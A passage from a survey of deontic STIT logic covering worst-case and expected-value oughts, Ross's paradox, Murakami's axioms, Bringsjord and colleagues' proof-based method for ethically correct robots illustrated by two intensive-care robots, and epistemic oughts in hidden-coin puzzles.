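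Sun and Baniasadi's *STIT based deontic logics for the miners puzzle* (2014) left time out of the model and replaced Horty's ordering with a comparison of worst outcomes. Blocking A or B might save nobody, while blocking neither saves at least nine. So blocking neither is the only optimal action, as it should be. Given that the miners are in A, blocking A is best, so the conditional oughts remain true. Qiu and Sun's *Deontic STIT logic, from logical paradox to security policy* (2017) revised this work with computer security in mind.

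However, the same rule gives an unacceptable result for McNamara's driver. The worst outcome of driving is death and the worst outcome of staying at home is a missed appointment, so α now has an obligation to stay at home, and she would have one every day.

Sun and Baniasadi also consider a version in which the miners are more plausibly in A. They compare only the most plausible worlds and conclude that we ought to block A, which seems too hasty. If the probability of A is 60%, blocking A saves six miners on average, while blocking neither shaft saves nine for certain. Blocking A saves more on average only if the probability is above 90%.

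### Ignorance, risk and games

In 2014, Bartha proposed treating Horty's deontic logic as a basic decision theory, to be strengthened when more information is available. This suggests a general reply to the charge that the definition yields too few obligations. If a rule for choosing ranks every dominating action above the one it dominates, and there are finitely many actions, then every action that is best by the rule is also optimal by Horty's definition. So the rule's best actions guarantee whatever Horty's optimal actions all guarantee. His oughts are the minimum that people with very different attitudes to risk can agree on, so we should expect them to seem few.

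Bartha then describes three stronger oughts. One is for agents who know nothing about probabilities and want to be cautious. It compares two actions by their worst outcomes, but only when neither dominates the other. Suppose a child can keep 5 dollars or bet them on a coin, and will have 10 dollars after heads and 5 after tails. The worst outcome is 5 dollars either way, so a simple worst-case rule ranks the two actions equally. Bartha's version requires the bet because betting dominates. In the original gamble, it requires α to keep her money.

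Bartha offers another ought for agents who know the chances. He attaches probabilities to the possible outcomes of each action and compares expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. This also handles the case where nobody tosses the coin unless α bets, because he can assign probabilities to the outcomes of betting without requiring matching background states. The values don't have to be exact. Suppose a fair coin decides the bet, a win is worth at least 9 and a loss at least 2. The expected value of betting is then at least 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5. That is more than the 5 dollars α could keep, so she ought to bet.

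The third is for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In Matching Pennies, α and β each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, β pays α a dollar, and otherwise α pays β a dollar. Neither heads nor tails dominates, so Horty's definition yields no obligation to show either. But α can also use a chance device to choose a side. If the device selects heads with probability p, her average winnings are 2p − 1 if β shows heads and 1 − 2p if β shows tails. The lower of these is highest when p is one half, where both are 0. Bartha ranks such randomised choices by their lowest expected value, so α ought to randomise evenly. This works only if using the device is a separate action at the moment of choice. If the device gave its result first, α would still face the same two actions, and the result would give her no reason to prefer either.

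### What expected value repairs, and what it costs

Comparing average outcomes resolves the miners case. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine, so the agent ought to block neither. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, gets this result in a logic that averages over the worlds an agent considers possible and treats them as equally likely.

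Expected value also restores the duty to drive. If keeping the appointment is worth 1, staying at home 0 and dying −1,000,000, α ought to drive as long as the risk of death is below about one in a million. She needs to know only that the risk is below this threshold, not its exact probability, which McNamara points out she doesn't know. Bartha's own version does not cover this case, because he limits probabilities to well-understood devices such as coins and dice. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) uses the agent's own degrees of belief instead.

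The definition may now yield too many obligations. At even odds, gambling and keeping the money are both worth 5 dollars on average, so both remain optimal. But if the winner gets 10 dollars and 2 cents, gambling is worth 5.01 dollars on average, and α ought to gamble. Horty devised his definition to avoid an obligation to gamble, and most people would think α may still decline.

Exact ties between expected values are rare, so there will usually be only one optimal action, and the agent ought to see to everything that action guarantees. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which applies such an ought to learning agents, keeps this part of Horty's clause, so an obligation is whatever all the actions with the highest expected value guarantee. Suppose α can drive to her appointment by the coast road, which passes a lighthouse, or by an inland road, and the coast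 road's expected value is higher by a thousandth of a point. She ought to take the coast road and ought also to see to it that she passes the lighthouse, and she may not take the inland road. Under dominance, if accidents were possible on both roads, she would be free to take either.

A strict utilitarian may accept all this, since on that view one ought always to do what is best. Others could treat actions as equally good when their expected values are close enough, but they would then have to decide how close. Cignarale attaches the "ought" to the action itself, which avoids calling its incidental effects obligatory. But the best action would still be the only one α could choose without violating an obligation.

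### Ross's letter

The rule that an agent ought to see to everything her optimal actions guarantee leads to Ross's paradox even when there are few obligations. If α ought to post a letter, the rule implies that she also ought to see to it that she posts it or burns it.

Stit theorists have sometimes claimed to avoid this paradox. Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, reports the argument that stit requires a real choice, so an agent who sees to something does not automatically see to its consequences. But Murakami adds that the paradox returns if we also assume that the agent can do what she is told.

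The deliberative operator does little to block the paradox, since α could usually also leave the letter in a drawer. Bentzen states the general rule in his thesis and credits the argument to the logician Frank Veltman. If α has a deliberative obligation to see to A, and it is possible that neither A nor B holds, then she also has one to see to A or B. The operator therefore blocks the paradox only where the disjunction is already settled, for instance if α can only post the letter or burn it.

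Is the extra obligation harmful? α still ought to post the letter, and burning it violates that obligation even though it satisfies the weaker one. Bentzen thinks the real danger lies in what people go on to infer:

1. You must post the letter.
2. So you must post it or burn it.
3. So you may post it or burn it.
4. So you may post it and you may burn it.
5. So you may burn it.

Horty's logic does not allow step 4. A permission to post or burn requires only one optimal history on which α does one or the other, and a history on which α posts is enough. But Bentzen points out that in ordinary speech a permission to do this or that is a permission to do either. An employer who tells a worker that she may work through July, when she may work or go on holiday, has withheld something important. He would not have done so if "or" merely made the permission less specific. Bentzen therefore keeps step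 4 and rejects step 2.

To do this, he applies "must" and "may" to types of action. Something of the type "post or burn" is a pair of actions, one a posting and the other a burning. The type is permissible only if both actions are acceptable, and required only if every acceptable pair is of this type. Since burning the letter is not acceptable, "you must post it or burn it" is false. The drawback is that "or" has a different meaning between actions than between statements.

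Sun and Baniasadi avoid the paradox differently. In the second of their two logics, an agent ought to see to A if she is able to do so and the worst result of seeing to it is better than the worst result when A is false. Suppose posting the letter is worth 10, leaving it in the drawer 5 and burning it 0. The agent ought to post the letter, because 10 is better than 0, the worst result of not posting it. She has no obligation to post it or burn it, because the worst result of doing so is 0, which is worse than the 5 for leaving it in the drawer. If the letter contained secrets, so that burning it was better than leaving it in the drawer, she would have such an obligation, and "post it or burn it" would be sensible advice. This result is attractive but depends on the same worst-case comparison that implies McNamara's driver should stay at home.

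If the miners are in shaft A, then in the objective sense we ought to block A, and it follows by inheritance that we ought to block a shaft. *Monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) objects that one way of blocking a shaft kills everybody, and concludes that we should reject inheritance. The obligation to post the letter or burn it has the same defect, since one way of complying is worse than doing neither. Horty's definition cannot reject inheritance, because any choice that guarantees that we block A also guarantees that we block a shaft.

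### One scale of value for everybody

Bartha's review of *Agency and Deontic Logic* raises a different kind of objection, to Horty's use of a single scale of value for all agents. Bartha argues that only a utilitarian can justify this, because it assumes that what is good for each person coincides with what is good overall. The choice of scale can reverse an agent's obligations, as a Prisoner's Dilemma shows. Each cell gives α's value and then β's.

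| | β stays silent | β confesses |
|---|---|---|
| α stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| α confesses | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the value of a history is the sum of the two numbers, staying silent leads to a value of 6 or 4 and confessing to 4 or 2. Staying silent dominates, so α ought to stay silent. If we use only α's own numbers, confessing gives her 4 or 1 and staying silent 3 or 0, so by the same definition of "ought" she ought to confess.

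Personal duties are also hard to represent on a common scale. Suppose α can prevent five other people from lying by telling one lie herself. If every lie makes a history worse by the same amount, she ought to lie. Many people think she ought not to, because her own honesty is her responsibility in a way that theirs is not. To represent this view, we need a scale on which α's lies count for more when we ask what α ought to do.

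Bartha's remedy is to let values differ between agents. His later treatment of Matching Pennies is a simple case, in which β's values are the negative of α's. But when agents have separate scales, the definition no longer determines what a group ought to do, because it doesn't specify whose scale ranks the group's actions.

His other proposal is to leave some histories unranked. This is more realistic, because some goods are hard to compare, but it makes the shortage of obligations worse. One action dominates another only if all the relevant histories are comparable, so leaving some unranked can only remove cases of dominance. Suppose the farmer's new seed yields an extra tonne of grain but harms the fish in the river. If grain and fish cannot be compared, neither seed dominates the other and she may sow either.

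The charge of bias applies to Horty's models more than to his logic. Murakami notes that the same axioms fit both models in which each agent has its own values and models that use only the values 0 and 1. An egoist and a utilitarian could therefore accept the same general principles about what individual agents ought to do while disagreeing about whether α ought to confess.

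## 2004 to 2006: axioms and machine-checked proofs for robots

*Utilitarian Deontic Logic* (Murakami 2004) gave a short list of axioms from which all the general principles of the dominance ought follow. Testing a principle with Horty's definition means reasoning about every possible arrangement of histories, actions and values. The axioms allow the principle to be derived line by line instead, and a computer can check each line. Within a year, a group of researchers was using the logic to argue that robots should act only on the basis of a proof.

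### Murakami's axioms

Murakami first simplified the models. A set of possible worlds replaces the histories through one moment, each agent's choice divides this set into actions, and every world has a value. The models need only one moment because the language has no words for "earlier" and "later". The operator ⊙ applies only to statements that an agent sees to something, because Murakami holds that duty makes sense only in connection with action.

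Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, write out axioms for the same operator as part of a larger system. Besides the tautologies of propositional logic, they are:

1. □(A → B) → (□A → □B), □A → A, □A → □□A, and ¬□A → □¬□A. These are the principles of the modal logic S5. Whatever follows from settled facts is settled, settled facts are true, and it is always settled whether something is settled.
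2. The same four principles with [α cstit: ...] in place of □. An agent sees to the consequences of what it sees to, and sees only to what is true. If it sees to something, it sees to it that it does, and if it doesn't, it sees to it that it doesn't.
3. □A → [α cstit: A]. Every action guarantees what is settled.
4. ⊙[α cstit: A → B] → (⊙[α cstit: A] → ⊙[α cstit: B]). Obligations extend to their consequences.
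5. □A → ⊙[α cstit: A]. An agent ought to see to whatever is settled.
6. □⊙[α cstit: A] ∨ □¬⊙[α cstit: A]. What an agent ought to do is the same on every history through the moment.
7. ⊙[α cstit: A] → ⊙[α cstit: [α cstit: A]]. An agent that ought to see to A ought to see to it that it does so itself.
8. ⊙[α cstit: A] → ◇[α cstit: A]. Ought implies can.
9. (◇[α cstit: A] ∧ ◇[β cstit: B]) → ◇([α cstit: A] ∧ [β cstit: B]), and likewise for any number of different agents. If each can do its part separately, they can all do so at once. This is the independence of agents.

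Murakami's own list also has an axiom about identity, for agents with more than one name. The two basic rules are to infer B from A and A → B, and to infer □A when A is a theorem.

The axioms do not include the principle that an agent never has conflicting obligations, but they imply it:

1. Suppose α ought to see to it that A and also ought to see to it that ¬A.
2. A → (¬A → (B ∧ ¬B)) is a tautology. By the second rule it is settled, so by axiom 5 α ought to see to it.
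3. By axiom 4, used twice, α ought to see to it that B ∧ ¬B.
4. By axiom 8, α is able to see to it that B ∧ ¬B.
5. By axiom 2, an agent sees only to what is true. So B ∧ ¬B is true on some history, which is impossible.

### What completeness and decidability give a machine

Murakami proved that the axioms are complete, which means that every valid formula (one true in all the models) has a proof. A program that lists all possible proofs will therefore eventually find a proof of any valid formula. If a formula is not valid, the program will run forever without showing that it is invalid.

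Her other result solves that problem by showing that any formula consistent with the axioms is true in some finite model that uses only the values 0 and 1. A second program can therefore list the finite models and look for one in which the formula is false. One of the two programs must succeed, so running both together always gives an answer, which is what it means for the logic to be decidable.

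Two values are enough because any model with finitely many actions can be converted to one that uses only 0 and 1. Each history that lies in an optimal action of every agent gets the value 1, and all the others get 0. By the independence of agents, at least one history gets a 1, and every agent has the same optimal actions as before. In the gamble, the values 10, 0, 5 and 5 all become 1, and both actions are still optimal. The formulas of the logic therefore cannot distinguish the gamble from a choice in which every outcome has the same value. The complications that Horty added for infinitely many actions also do not change which formulas are valid.

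Murakami concluded that this version of Horty's theory does not differ essentially from standard deontic logic. Its "ought" obeys the same basic principles, so it leads to the same paradoxes. She recommended considering operators under which an agent can see to something without seeing to all its consequences.

### Acting only on proof

In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello encoded Horty's logic in Athena, a system in which people write proofs and a computer checks them. Their purpose was to make robots trustworthy. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that a robot should perform an action only if there is a proof that the action is permissible, in a deontic logic that people have selected. Bringsjord (2006), in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*,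 divides this into four steps:

1. Human overseers choose an ethical theory, principles or rules.
2. They or their engineers express these in a deontic logic.
3. Programmers mechanise the logic.
4. The robot performs an action only if a proof shows that the formalised rules permit it.

The premises of such a proof include the ethical code, general truths (for example, about the order of time), and facts about where the robot works (such as the floor plan of a hospital).

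Bringsjord and colleagues favour proof because they distrust testing. A robot may pass every test and still do something terrible in the next case, whereas a proof covers every case in which its premises are true. This is an advantage, but someone still has to establish the premises. For example, a proof that a robot will never withhold medication is of little use if its sensors cannot identify the drug in a syringe, and engineers usually test sensors to find out whether they can.

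Arkoudas and his colleagues used natural deduction, in which one makes a supposition, derives something from it and then discharges the supposition, much as mathematicians do. Such a proof can be translated into English, so a nurse could learn why a robot refused an order. Many automatic provers instead use resolution, whose output few people can read.

Bringsjord and colleagues describe a simple way to encode the deontic logic for an ordinary first-order prover. The logic's operators become functions that build names of formulas, and a predicate T marks the formulas that are theorems, so the axioms become statements about T. For example, "R1 ought to see to it that life support does not end" becomes T(o(r1, n(term))), where o stands for "ought to see to it that" and n for "not".

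Athena could check a proof, but the 2005 work did not include a proof search guaranteed to stop. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, add that the 2005 work did not generate explicit proofs automatically or explain why a search had failed. Murakami's theorem implied that a machine could always reach an answer, but the Athena encoding did not yet use this result.

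Proving that an action is permissible is also harder than it sounds, because it requires proving that an obligation is absent. In Horty's logic, a robot may see to A if it has no obligation to see to ¬A. One can prove from a list of duties that a robot may do what it must, but little else. For example, a code that requires only that the robot keep a ventilator running does not imply that the robot may open the blinds, because the code is consistent with a duty to keep them shut.

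Bringsjord and colleagues say that a real code would classify every basic action as permissible, forbidden or obligatory. This solves the problem but makes the code very long. If the automated reasoning reaches no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour and consults people. But waiting is also an action in a stit model, so a robot that waits beside a patient in pain may be violating the code.

### Two robots in intensive care

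The 2006 paper illustrates the method with an example set in 2020, in which two robots are on night duty in an intensive-care unit. R1 looks after a patient on life support, who will probably come off it gradually as she recovers. R2 looks after a patient in fair condition but in extreme pain, who needs a very expensive drug.

Each robot could do something harmful. R1 could end its patient's life support without authorisation, so that her organs could go to five people who will soon die without transplants. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. E stands for "R1's patient loses life support" and D for "the drug comes late".

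There are four candidate ethical codes. J and J* are harsh, and M and M* are mild. (Bringsjord and colleagues call the mild ones O and O*, which would be confusing next to the operator O.)

| Code | Duties of R1 | Duties of R2 |
|---|---|---|
| J | ⊙[R1 cstit: E] | none |
| J* | ⊙[R1 cstit: E] | ⊙[R2 cstit: D] |
| M | none | ⊙[R2 cstit: ¬D] |
| M* | ⊙[R1 cstit: ¬E] | ⊙[R2 cstit: ¬D] |

Four more premises grade the outcomes, using a plus sign for good, a minus sign for bad, and exclamation marks for emphasis.

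| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| R1 maintains life support | +!! | − |
| R1 ends life support | −! | −!! |

The overseers then ask of each code whether it implies the outcome +!!. The answer is yes for M* and no for the other three. Put into English, the proof for M* is:

1. Suppose M* is in force. Then R1 ought to see to it that life support continues, and R2 ought to see to it that the drug is on time.
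2. Both robots do what they ought. So R1 maintains life support and R2 gives the drug on time.
3. This combination leads to the best outcome.

The other codes fail because they allow or require harm. Under M, R1 has no duties and might end life support. J requires R1 to end it, and J* requires both harmful actions.

Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the best result "can be obtained only if" M* is in force. This is too strong, because a "no" answer means only that a code does not guarantee the result. Under M, R1 might still leave life support on.

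### What the proof assumes

Step 2 relies on a premise that the paper calls the assumption that robots meet all "stringent" obligations. A stringent obligation is an obligation to see to it that one has an obligation. In symbols, for either robot R:

⊙[R cstit: ⊙[R cstit: A]] → [R cstit: A].

The paper illustrates the difference with a meeting. You may have an ordinary obligation to arrive on time, but your obligation is more severe if you ought to see to it that you have that obligation. This sounds like a modest assumption that robots obey only their most serious duties. But in this logic every obligation is stringent:

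- Suppose R ought to see to A. By axiom 6 this is settled, and by axiom 5 R ought to see to whatever is settled. So R ought to see to it that it ought to see to A.
- Conversely, suppose R ought to see to it that it ought to see to A. By axiom 8 R is able to do this, so on some history it ought to see to A. By axiom 6 it then has the same obligation on every history.

The premise is therefore equivalent to ⊙[R cstit: A] → [R cstit: A], or "the robot does everything it ought to do".

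Bringsjord and colleagues compare the premise to a theorem of ordinary modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. The corresponding theorem here, ◇⊙[R cstit: A] → ⊙[R cstit: A], follows from axiom 6. But its conclusion is that the robot has an obligation, whereas the premise's conclusion is that the robot acts on it. The premise is not valid, since the farmer ought to sow the new seed but sows the old one. So the example proves that robots under M* will produce the best outcome if they are obedient, and the engineers still have to ensure that they are.

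The example also makes no use of Horty's definition of what an agent ought to do. The duties are premises, and nothing in the proof compares actions or finds an optimal one. Yet the definition would have supplied the duties. Number the outcomes from 3 for the best to 0 for the worst:

| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| R1 maintains life support | 3 | 2 |
| R1 ends life support | 1 | 0 |

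Maintaining life support is better for R1 whatever R2 does, since 3 > 1 and 2 > 0. Giving the drug on time is better for R2 whatever R1 does, since 3 > 2 and 1 > 0. So each robot has only one optimal action, and the robots' duties are exactly those of M*.

On these values, the harsh codes assign duties that the robots do not have. A utilitarian who accepted J would count the lives of the five people waiting for organs and might rank ending life support as better in both columns. The same definition would then give R1 the duty that J assigns, so on Horty's theory the underlying disagreement is over the values.

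Bringsjord and colleagues avoided numbers so that their method would suit any ethical theory, including those that do not judge actions by their results. This is a reasonable aim, but they choose a code by its results. They ask which code guarantees the best outcome, so the overseers must already know which outcome is best.

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, showed that the example depends little on agency. They rewrote it in standard deontic logic and translated the result into a form that the theorem prover Hyper can decide. To test each code, they added the premises that the code was in force and that some ideal world lacked the best outcome. Hyper found a contradiction only for M*, so under M* the best outcome holds in every ideal world. This version needs no premise about obedience, because it concludes only that the best outcome ought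 to occur.

### When somebody breaks a rule

Bringsjord and colleagues name three problems for their method. The first is that people will sometimes fail to do their duty, and robots that work with them will have to cope with this. It raises Chisholm's puzzle about the man who ought to help his neighbours. In the hospital version, a surgeon called Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation but does not. If he operates, he ought to tell the patient that he will, and if he doesn't, he ought not to. Let S be "Jones operates" and T "Jones tells the patient that he will operate". The premises are OS, O(S → T), ¬S → O¬T and ¬S. In standard deontic logic, the premises again imply both OT and O¬T, which contradict each other.

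One can try writing the conditionals differently. Furbach and colleagues used Hyper to test three versions of a similar story, in which a man ought not to steal and ought to be punished if he does. The results carry over to Jones:

- If one conditional has O in front and the other has O inside, as above, the premises are inconsistent.
- If both have O in front, the premises are consistent, but O(¬S → ¬T) follows from OS alone. By the same reasoning, so does O(¬S → T), so the formula does not express a real duty about what to do after a failure.
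- If both have O inside, the premises are again consistent, but S → OT follows from the mere fact that Jones does not operate. It would follow just as well if he had no duty to tell anyone anything.

Furbach and colleagues prefer the last version because it lets us infer that he ought to be punished from the fact that he steals. But it still makes one of the story's four statements redundant, although each seems to add something the others don't.

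If we write the conditionals in the same way, replacing O with the dominance ought, ⊙[Jones cstit: ...], leads to the same contradiction, by axiom 4 and the ban on conflicting obligations. Horty's conditional ought would avoid the contradiction, but Murakami's language does not contain one, so the logic that Arkoudas and his colleagues mechanised lacked it.

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that R1 may end its patient's life support. Four true sentences about a negligent surgeon could therefore make every action provably permissible for a robot that acts only on proof.

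The obedience premise creates the same danger even without conditional duties. If R1 malfunctions and ends life support under M*, its duty and the premise together still imply that it does not end life support, which is a contradiction. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover situations that unethical robots have helped to cause. In 2006 they were working on logics that could handle violated duties.

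### Speed and the need for a code

The second problem is speed, because more expressive logics are slower to reason with. Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that a robot's code, background truths and local facts would total no more than about four million formulas. They thought provers could already handle that many quickly enough, and expected further improvements.

The formulas are numerous and can also be hard to decide. Lyon and van Berkel report a result by Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2008) that deciding formulas of stit logic with several agents is NEXPTIME-complete, even without an "ought". No algorithm can therefore decide all such formulas in time polynomial in their length. A decidable logic can still be too slow for a busy ward, although formulas about two robots with two actions each are easy to decide.

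The third problem is that the method requires an ethical code that somebody can write down. Bringsjord and colleagues advise against using robots in life-or-death situations if experts cannot state the governing principles in clear English.

Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm, is hard to formalise. The paper sketches it in a footnote roughly as: for every robot x, every human y and every state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that ¬p. Even this sketch requires a richer logic than Murakami's, because it quantifies over states of affairs.

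The formula also conflicts with her axioms. Suppose a patient has arrived with a broken leg. The fracture is injurious and settled, so the law implies that every robot ought to see to it that the fracture did not happen, while axiom 5 implies that every robot ought to see to it that the fracture did happen. The law has to be limited to harms the robot can prevent. Someone also has to decide what counts as injurious, and surgery would be an awkward case.

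### Since 2006

Some of the assumptions behind the project no longer hold. Bringsjord and colleagues thought that machines could not work directly with natural language, and would not for the foreseeable future, so one could not simply give a robot Asimov's laws and tell it to obey them. Large language models now take instructions in plain English and can also translate them into logical formulas.

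Bringsjord also thought that people would have to help with the proofs because machines are "such dim reasoners". AI systems now find difficult proofs without help, and proof checkers can verify them. The original reason for wanting a proof still holds, since a robot that usually follows an instruction may fail to follow it in the next case. But now that people need to supply less of the formal reasoning, it matters more that they check that the formulas mean what the English rules meant.

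Bringsjord's group later moved to richer logics. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) formalised a principle about when one may take an action with both good and bad effects, and used their system to simulate cases.

Other researchers kept the stit framework. Meder (2018), in *Deontic Agency and Moral Luck*, encoded a stit logic with operators for time in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic. Its tools include Sledgehammer, which searches for proofs, and Nitpick, which searches for counterexamples. Meder tested the system on examples of moral luck, including drunk drivers and an attempted murder. The duties again come from explicit rules, which he adds through a separate logic of norms.

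Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues stay closer to Horty in *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*. They use a knowledge-base system called IDP to combine his logic with one for rule-based ethics. In the part they take from Horty, each possible world has a utility, and an agent ought to see to whatever its optimal choices guarantee. The duties in that part follow from the utilities, as the hospital robots' duties would have if Bringsjord and colleagues had used Horty's definition.

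Lyon and van Berkel's procedure always stops with either a proof or a countermodel. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead check whether an obligation holds in a given model of a self-driving car. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) adds time to the language. Its axioms are complete, and the logic is still decidable. It can express duties that persist from one moment to the next, which Murakami's single-moment language cannot.

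## 2017 to 2021: what the agent knows and believes

In the miners case, Horty's definition implies that the rescuers ought to block the shaft the miners are in, even though the rescuers don't know which one it is. Such an obligation may be correct, but an agent who can't tell which situation it is in can't use it to decide. Between 2017 and 2021, stit theorists added knowledge and belief to the logic to define obligations an agent can act on.

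### Three bets on a hidden coin

In *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (2018), Broersen and Ramírez Abarca credit Horty and the philosopher Eric Pacuit with three puzzles about a coin. Horty discusses them himself in *Epistemic Oughts in Stit Semantics* (2019). In one version, β puts a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it from α, who can then bet heads, bet tails or refrain. The puzzles differ only in how much refraining is worth.

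| | Coin is heads up | Coin is tails up |
|---|---|---|
| α bets heads | 10 | 0 |
| α bets tails | 0 | 10 |
| α refrains (puzzle 1) | 5 | 5 |
| α refrains (puzzle 2) | 10 | 10 |
| α refrains (puzzle 3) | 0 | 0 |

Let m₁ be the moment of α's choice if the coin is heads up, and m₂ the moment of her choice if it is tails up. She can't tell which of the two she is at.

In puzzle 1, betting heads is the only optimal action at m₁, and betting tails is the only one at m₂. So α doesn't know which bet she ought to make, but she knows that she ought to see to it that she gambles, because she has this obligation at both moments. Yet gambling may leave her with nothing when she could have had 5 for certain, and few people would say that she must gamble.

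In puzzle 2, refraining is the sensible choice because it is worth as much as a winning bet and carries no risk. But at m₁ betting heads is also worth 10, so both actions are optimal and α has no obligation to refrain. The same is true of betting tails at m₂. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca use a simpler version in which α can only bet heads or refrain. In that version, she ought to refrain if the coin is tails up but not if it is heads up, so she still can't know that she ought to refrain.

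In puzzle 3, the winning bet is the only optimal action at each moment. α therefore ought to see to it that she wins, and she knows this, but knowing it doesn't help her choose a side. She can win only in the sense that one of her available actions would win, just as someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can open it by entering the right numbers. She can't win knowingly. Horty's "ought implies can" holds here, but the corresponding principle for knowledge fails.

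These results depend on the coin being in place before α chooses. If β placed it at the same moment as α bet, the two sides of the coin would be background states, and the original definition would give the intuitive answer every time. In puzzle 1, no action would dominate another. In puzzle 2, refraining would dominate both bets. In puzzle 3, both bets would dominate refraining, so α ought to gamble, but neither bet would guarantee a win. α can see the same things whether β places the coin before the bet or at the same moment, so it seems wrong that her obligations as a decision-maker should change. Both solutions below in effect treat a hidden past as still open.

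### Horty and Pacuit's answer: types of action

Betting heads at m₁ and betting heads at m₂ share no histories, and the tree does not mark them as the same kind of action. *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit 2017) added action types to supply this information. An action type is something that agents can do repeatedly, such as opening a window. An action token is one agent's performance of a type at one moment, such as opening the bedroom window at eight on Monday morning. Horty and Pacuit used types to define what an agent knowingly does and what it is able to do knowingly, and Horty then extended the approach to obligations.

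Each token in the model carries a label that gives its type. Write τ(m) for the token of type τ at moment m. Two conditions govern what α knows. Her ignorance holds between whole moments, so that if she can't tell m₁ from m₂, she can't tell any history through one from any history through the other. And moments that she can't tell apart must offer her the same types. A new operator then expresses what she does knowingly:

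[α kstit: A] is true at m/h if and only if the type of action α performs on h guarantees A at every moment she can't tell apart from m.

If the coin is heads up and α bets heads, she sees to it, in the cstit sense, that she wins. She doesn't do so in the kstit sense, because the same type of action loses at m₂.

Horty's new ought compares types in the way that his original one compared tokens:

τ ≼ τ′ if and only if τ(m′) ≤ τ′(m′) for every moment m′ that α can't tell apart from m.

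A type is optimal if no other available type dominates it. With finitely many actions:

The formula ⊙[α kstit: A] is true at m/h if and only if, for every optimal type τ and every moment m′ that α can't tell apart from m, τ(m′) guarantees A.

Applied to puzzle 2, this gives:

1. At m₁, refraining and betting heads are both worth 10. At m₂, refraining is worth 10 and betting heads 0. So refraining dominates betting heads.
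2. By the same reasoning with the sides reversed, refraining dominates betting tails.
3. Refraining is the only optimal type, and α doesn't gamble at either moment if she refrains. So she ought to refrain.
4. The comparison covers both moments, so the result is the same whichever one she is at, and she knows that she ought to refrain.

In puzzle 1, each type does better than each of the others at one of the moments, so all three are optimal and α has no obligation to gamble. In puzzle 3, refraining is never better than a bet and is sometimes worse, so α ought to gamble but has no obligation to win.

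### Objective and subjective oughts without types

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca reach the same answers without labelling anything. In their models, ignorance holds between pairs of a moment and a history. Let α bet heads on h₁, bet tails on h₂ and refrain on h₃, all of which pass through m₁, and let her do the same on h₄, h₅ and h₆, which pass through m₂. She can't tell m₁/h₁ from m₂/h₄, m₁/h₂ from m₂/h₅, or m₁/h₃ from m₂/h₆. But she can tell m₁/h₁ from m₁/h₂, because she knows which bet she is making. Knowledge has the usual definition:

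[α knows: A] is true at m/h if and only if A is true at every pair that α can't tell apart from m/h.

This is what she knows once she acts. What she knows beforehand is whatever she would know whichever action she chose, □[α knows: A].

The pairs do the work that labels did for Horty. For an action K at m, its *epistemic cluster* at another moment m′ contains every history h′ such that α can't tell m′/h′ from m/h for some h in K. Write it C(K, m′). In the puzzles, the cluster at m₂ of betting heads at m₁ is {h₄}, which is simply betting heads at m₂. Actions now have a subjective ordering alongside Horty's:

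K ≼ₛ K′ if and only if C(K, m′) ∩ S ≤ C(K′, m′) ∩ S, for every moment m′ that α can't tell apart from m and every background state S at m′.

An action is subjectively optimal if no other available action dominates it in this ordering. The objective ought is Horty's dominance ought, unchanged. The subjective ought, with finitely many actions, is:

⊙ˢ[α cstit: A] is true at m/h if and only if, for every subjectively optimal action K and every moment m′ that α can't tell apart from m, A is true on every history in C(K, m′).

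In puzzle 2, refraining at m₁ is {h₃} and its cluster at m₂ is {h₆}. Both histories are worth 10. The histories for betting heads, h₁ and h₄, are worth 10 and 0, and those for betting tails, h₂ and h₅, are worth 0 and 10. Refraining is again the only optimal choice, so α subjectively ought to refrain. She has no such objective obligation, because a winning bet is just as good.

In puzzle 3, the objective ought requires α to win, while the subjective ought requires only that she gamble. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) listed refraining among the subjectively optimal actions, which would have left α with no subjective obligation to gamble. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca 2023) corrects the error.

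So neither ought implies the other, but with finitely many actions, some action always satisfies both. If an objectively optimal action isn't subjectively optimal, some subjectively optimal action dominates it in the subjective ordering. That action is at least as good at α's actual moment, so it is objectively optimal too.

Two conditions on the models keep knowledge and action in step:

- [α knows: A] → [α cstit: A]. At the moment of choice, α knows nothing beyond what her own action guarantees.
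- ◇[α knows: A] → [α knows: ◇A]. If α could act so as to know that A, then she knows that A is possible. Together with the previous condition, this means that she can knowingly do the same things at all the moments she can't tell apart.

A drawback of limiting α's knowledge in this way is that she can never know what somebody else is choosing at the same moment. McNamara's driver therefore can't know that the other motorist will stop, so she has no subjective obligation to drive.

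The axioms for the subjective ought are:

1. ⊙ˢ[α cstit: A → B] → (⊙ˢ[α cstit: A] → ⊙ˢ[α cstit: B]).
2. ⊙ˢ[α cstit: A] → ⊙ˢ[α cstit: [α knows: A]]. If α ought to see to something, she ought to do so knowingly.
3. [α knows: □A] → ⊙ˢ[α cstit: A]. α ought to see to whatever she knows to be settled.
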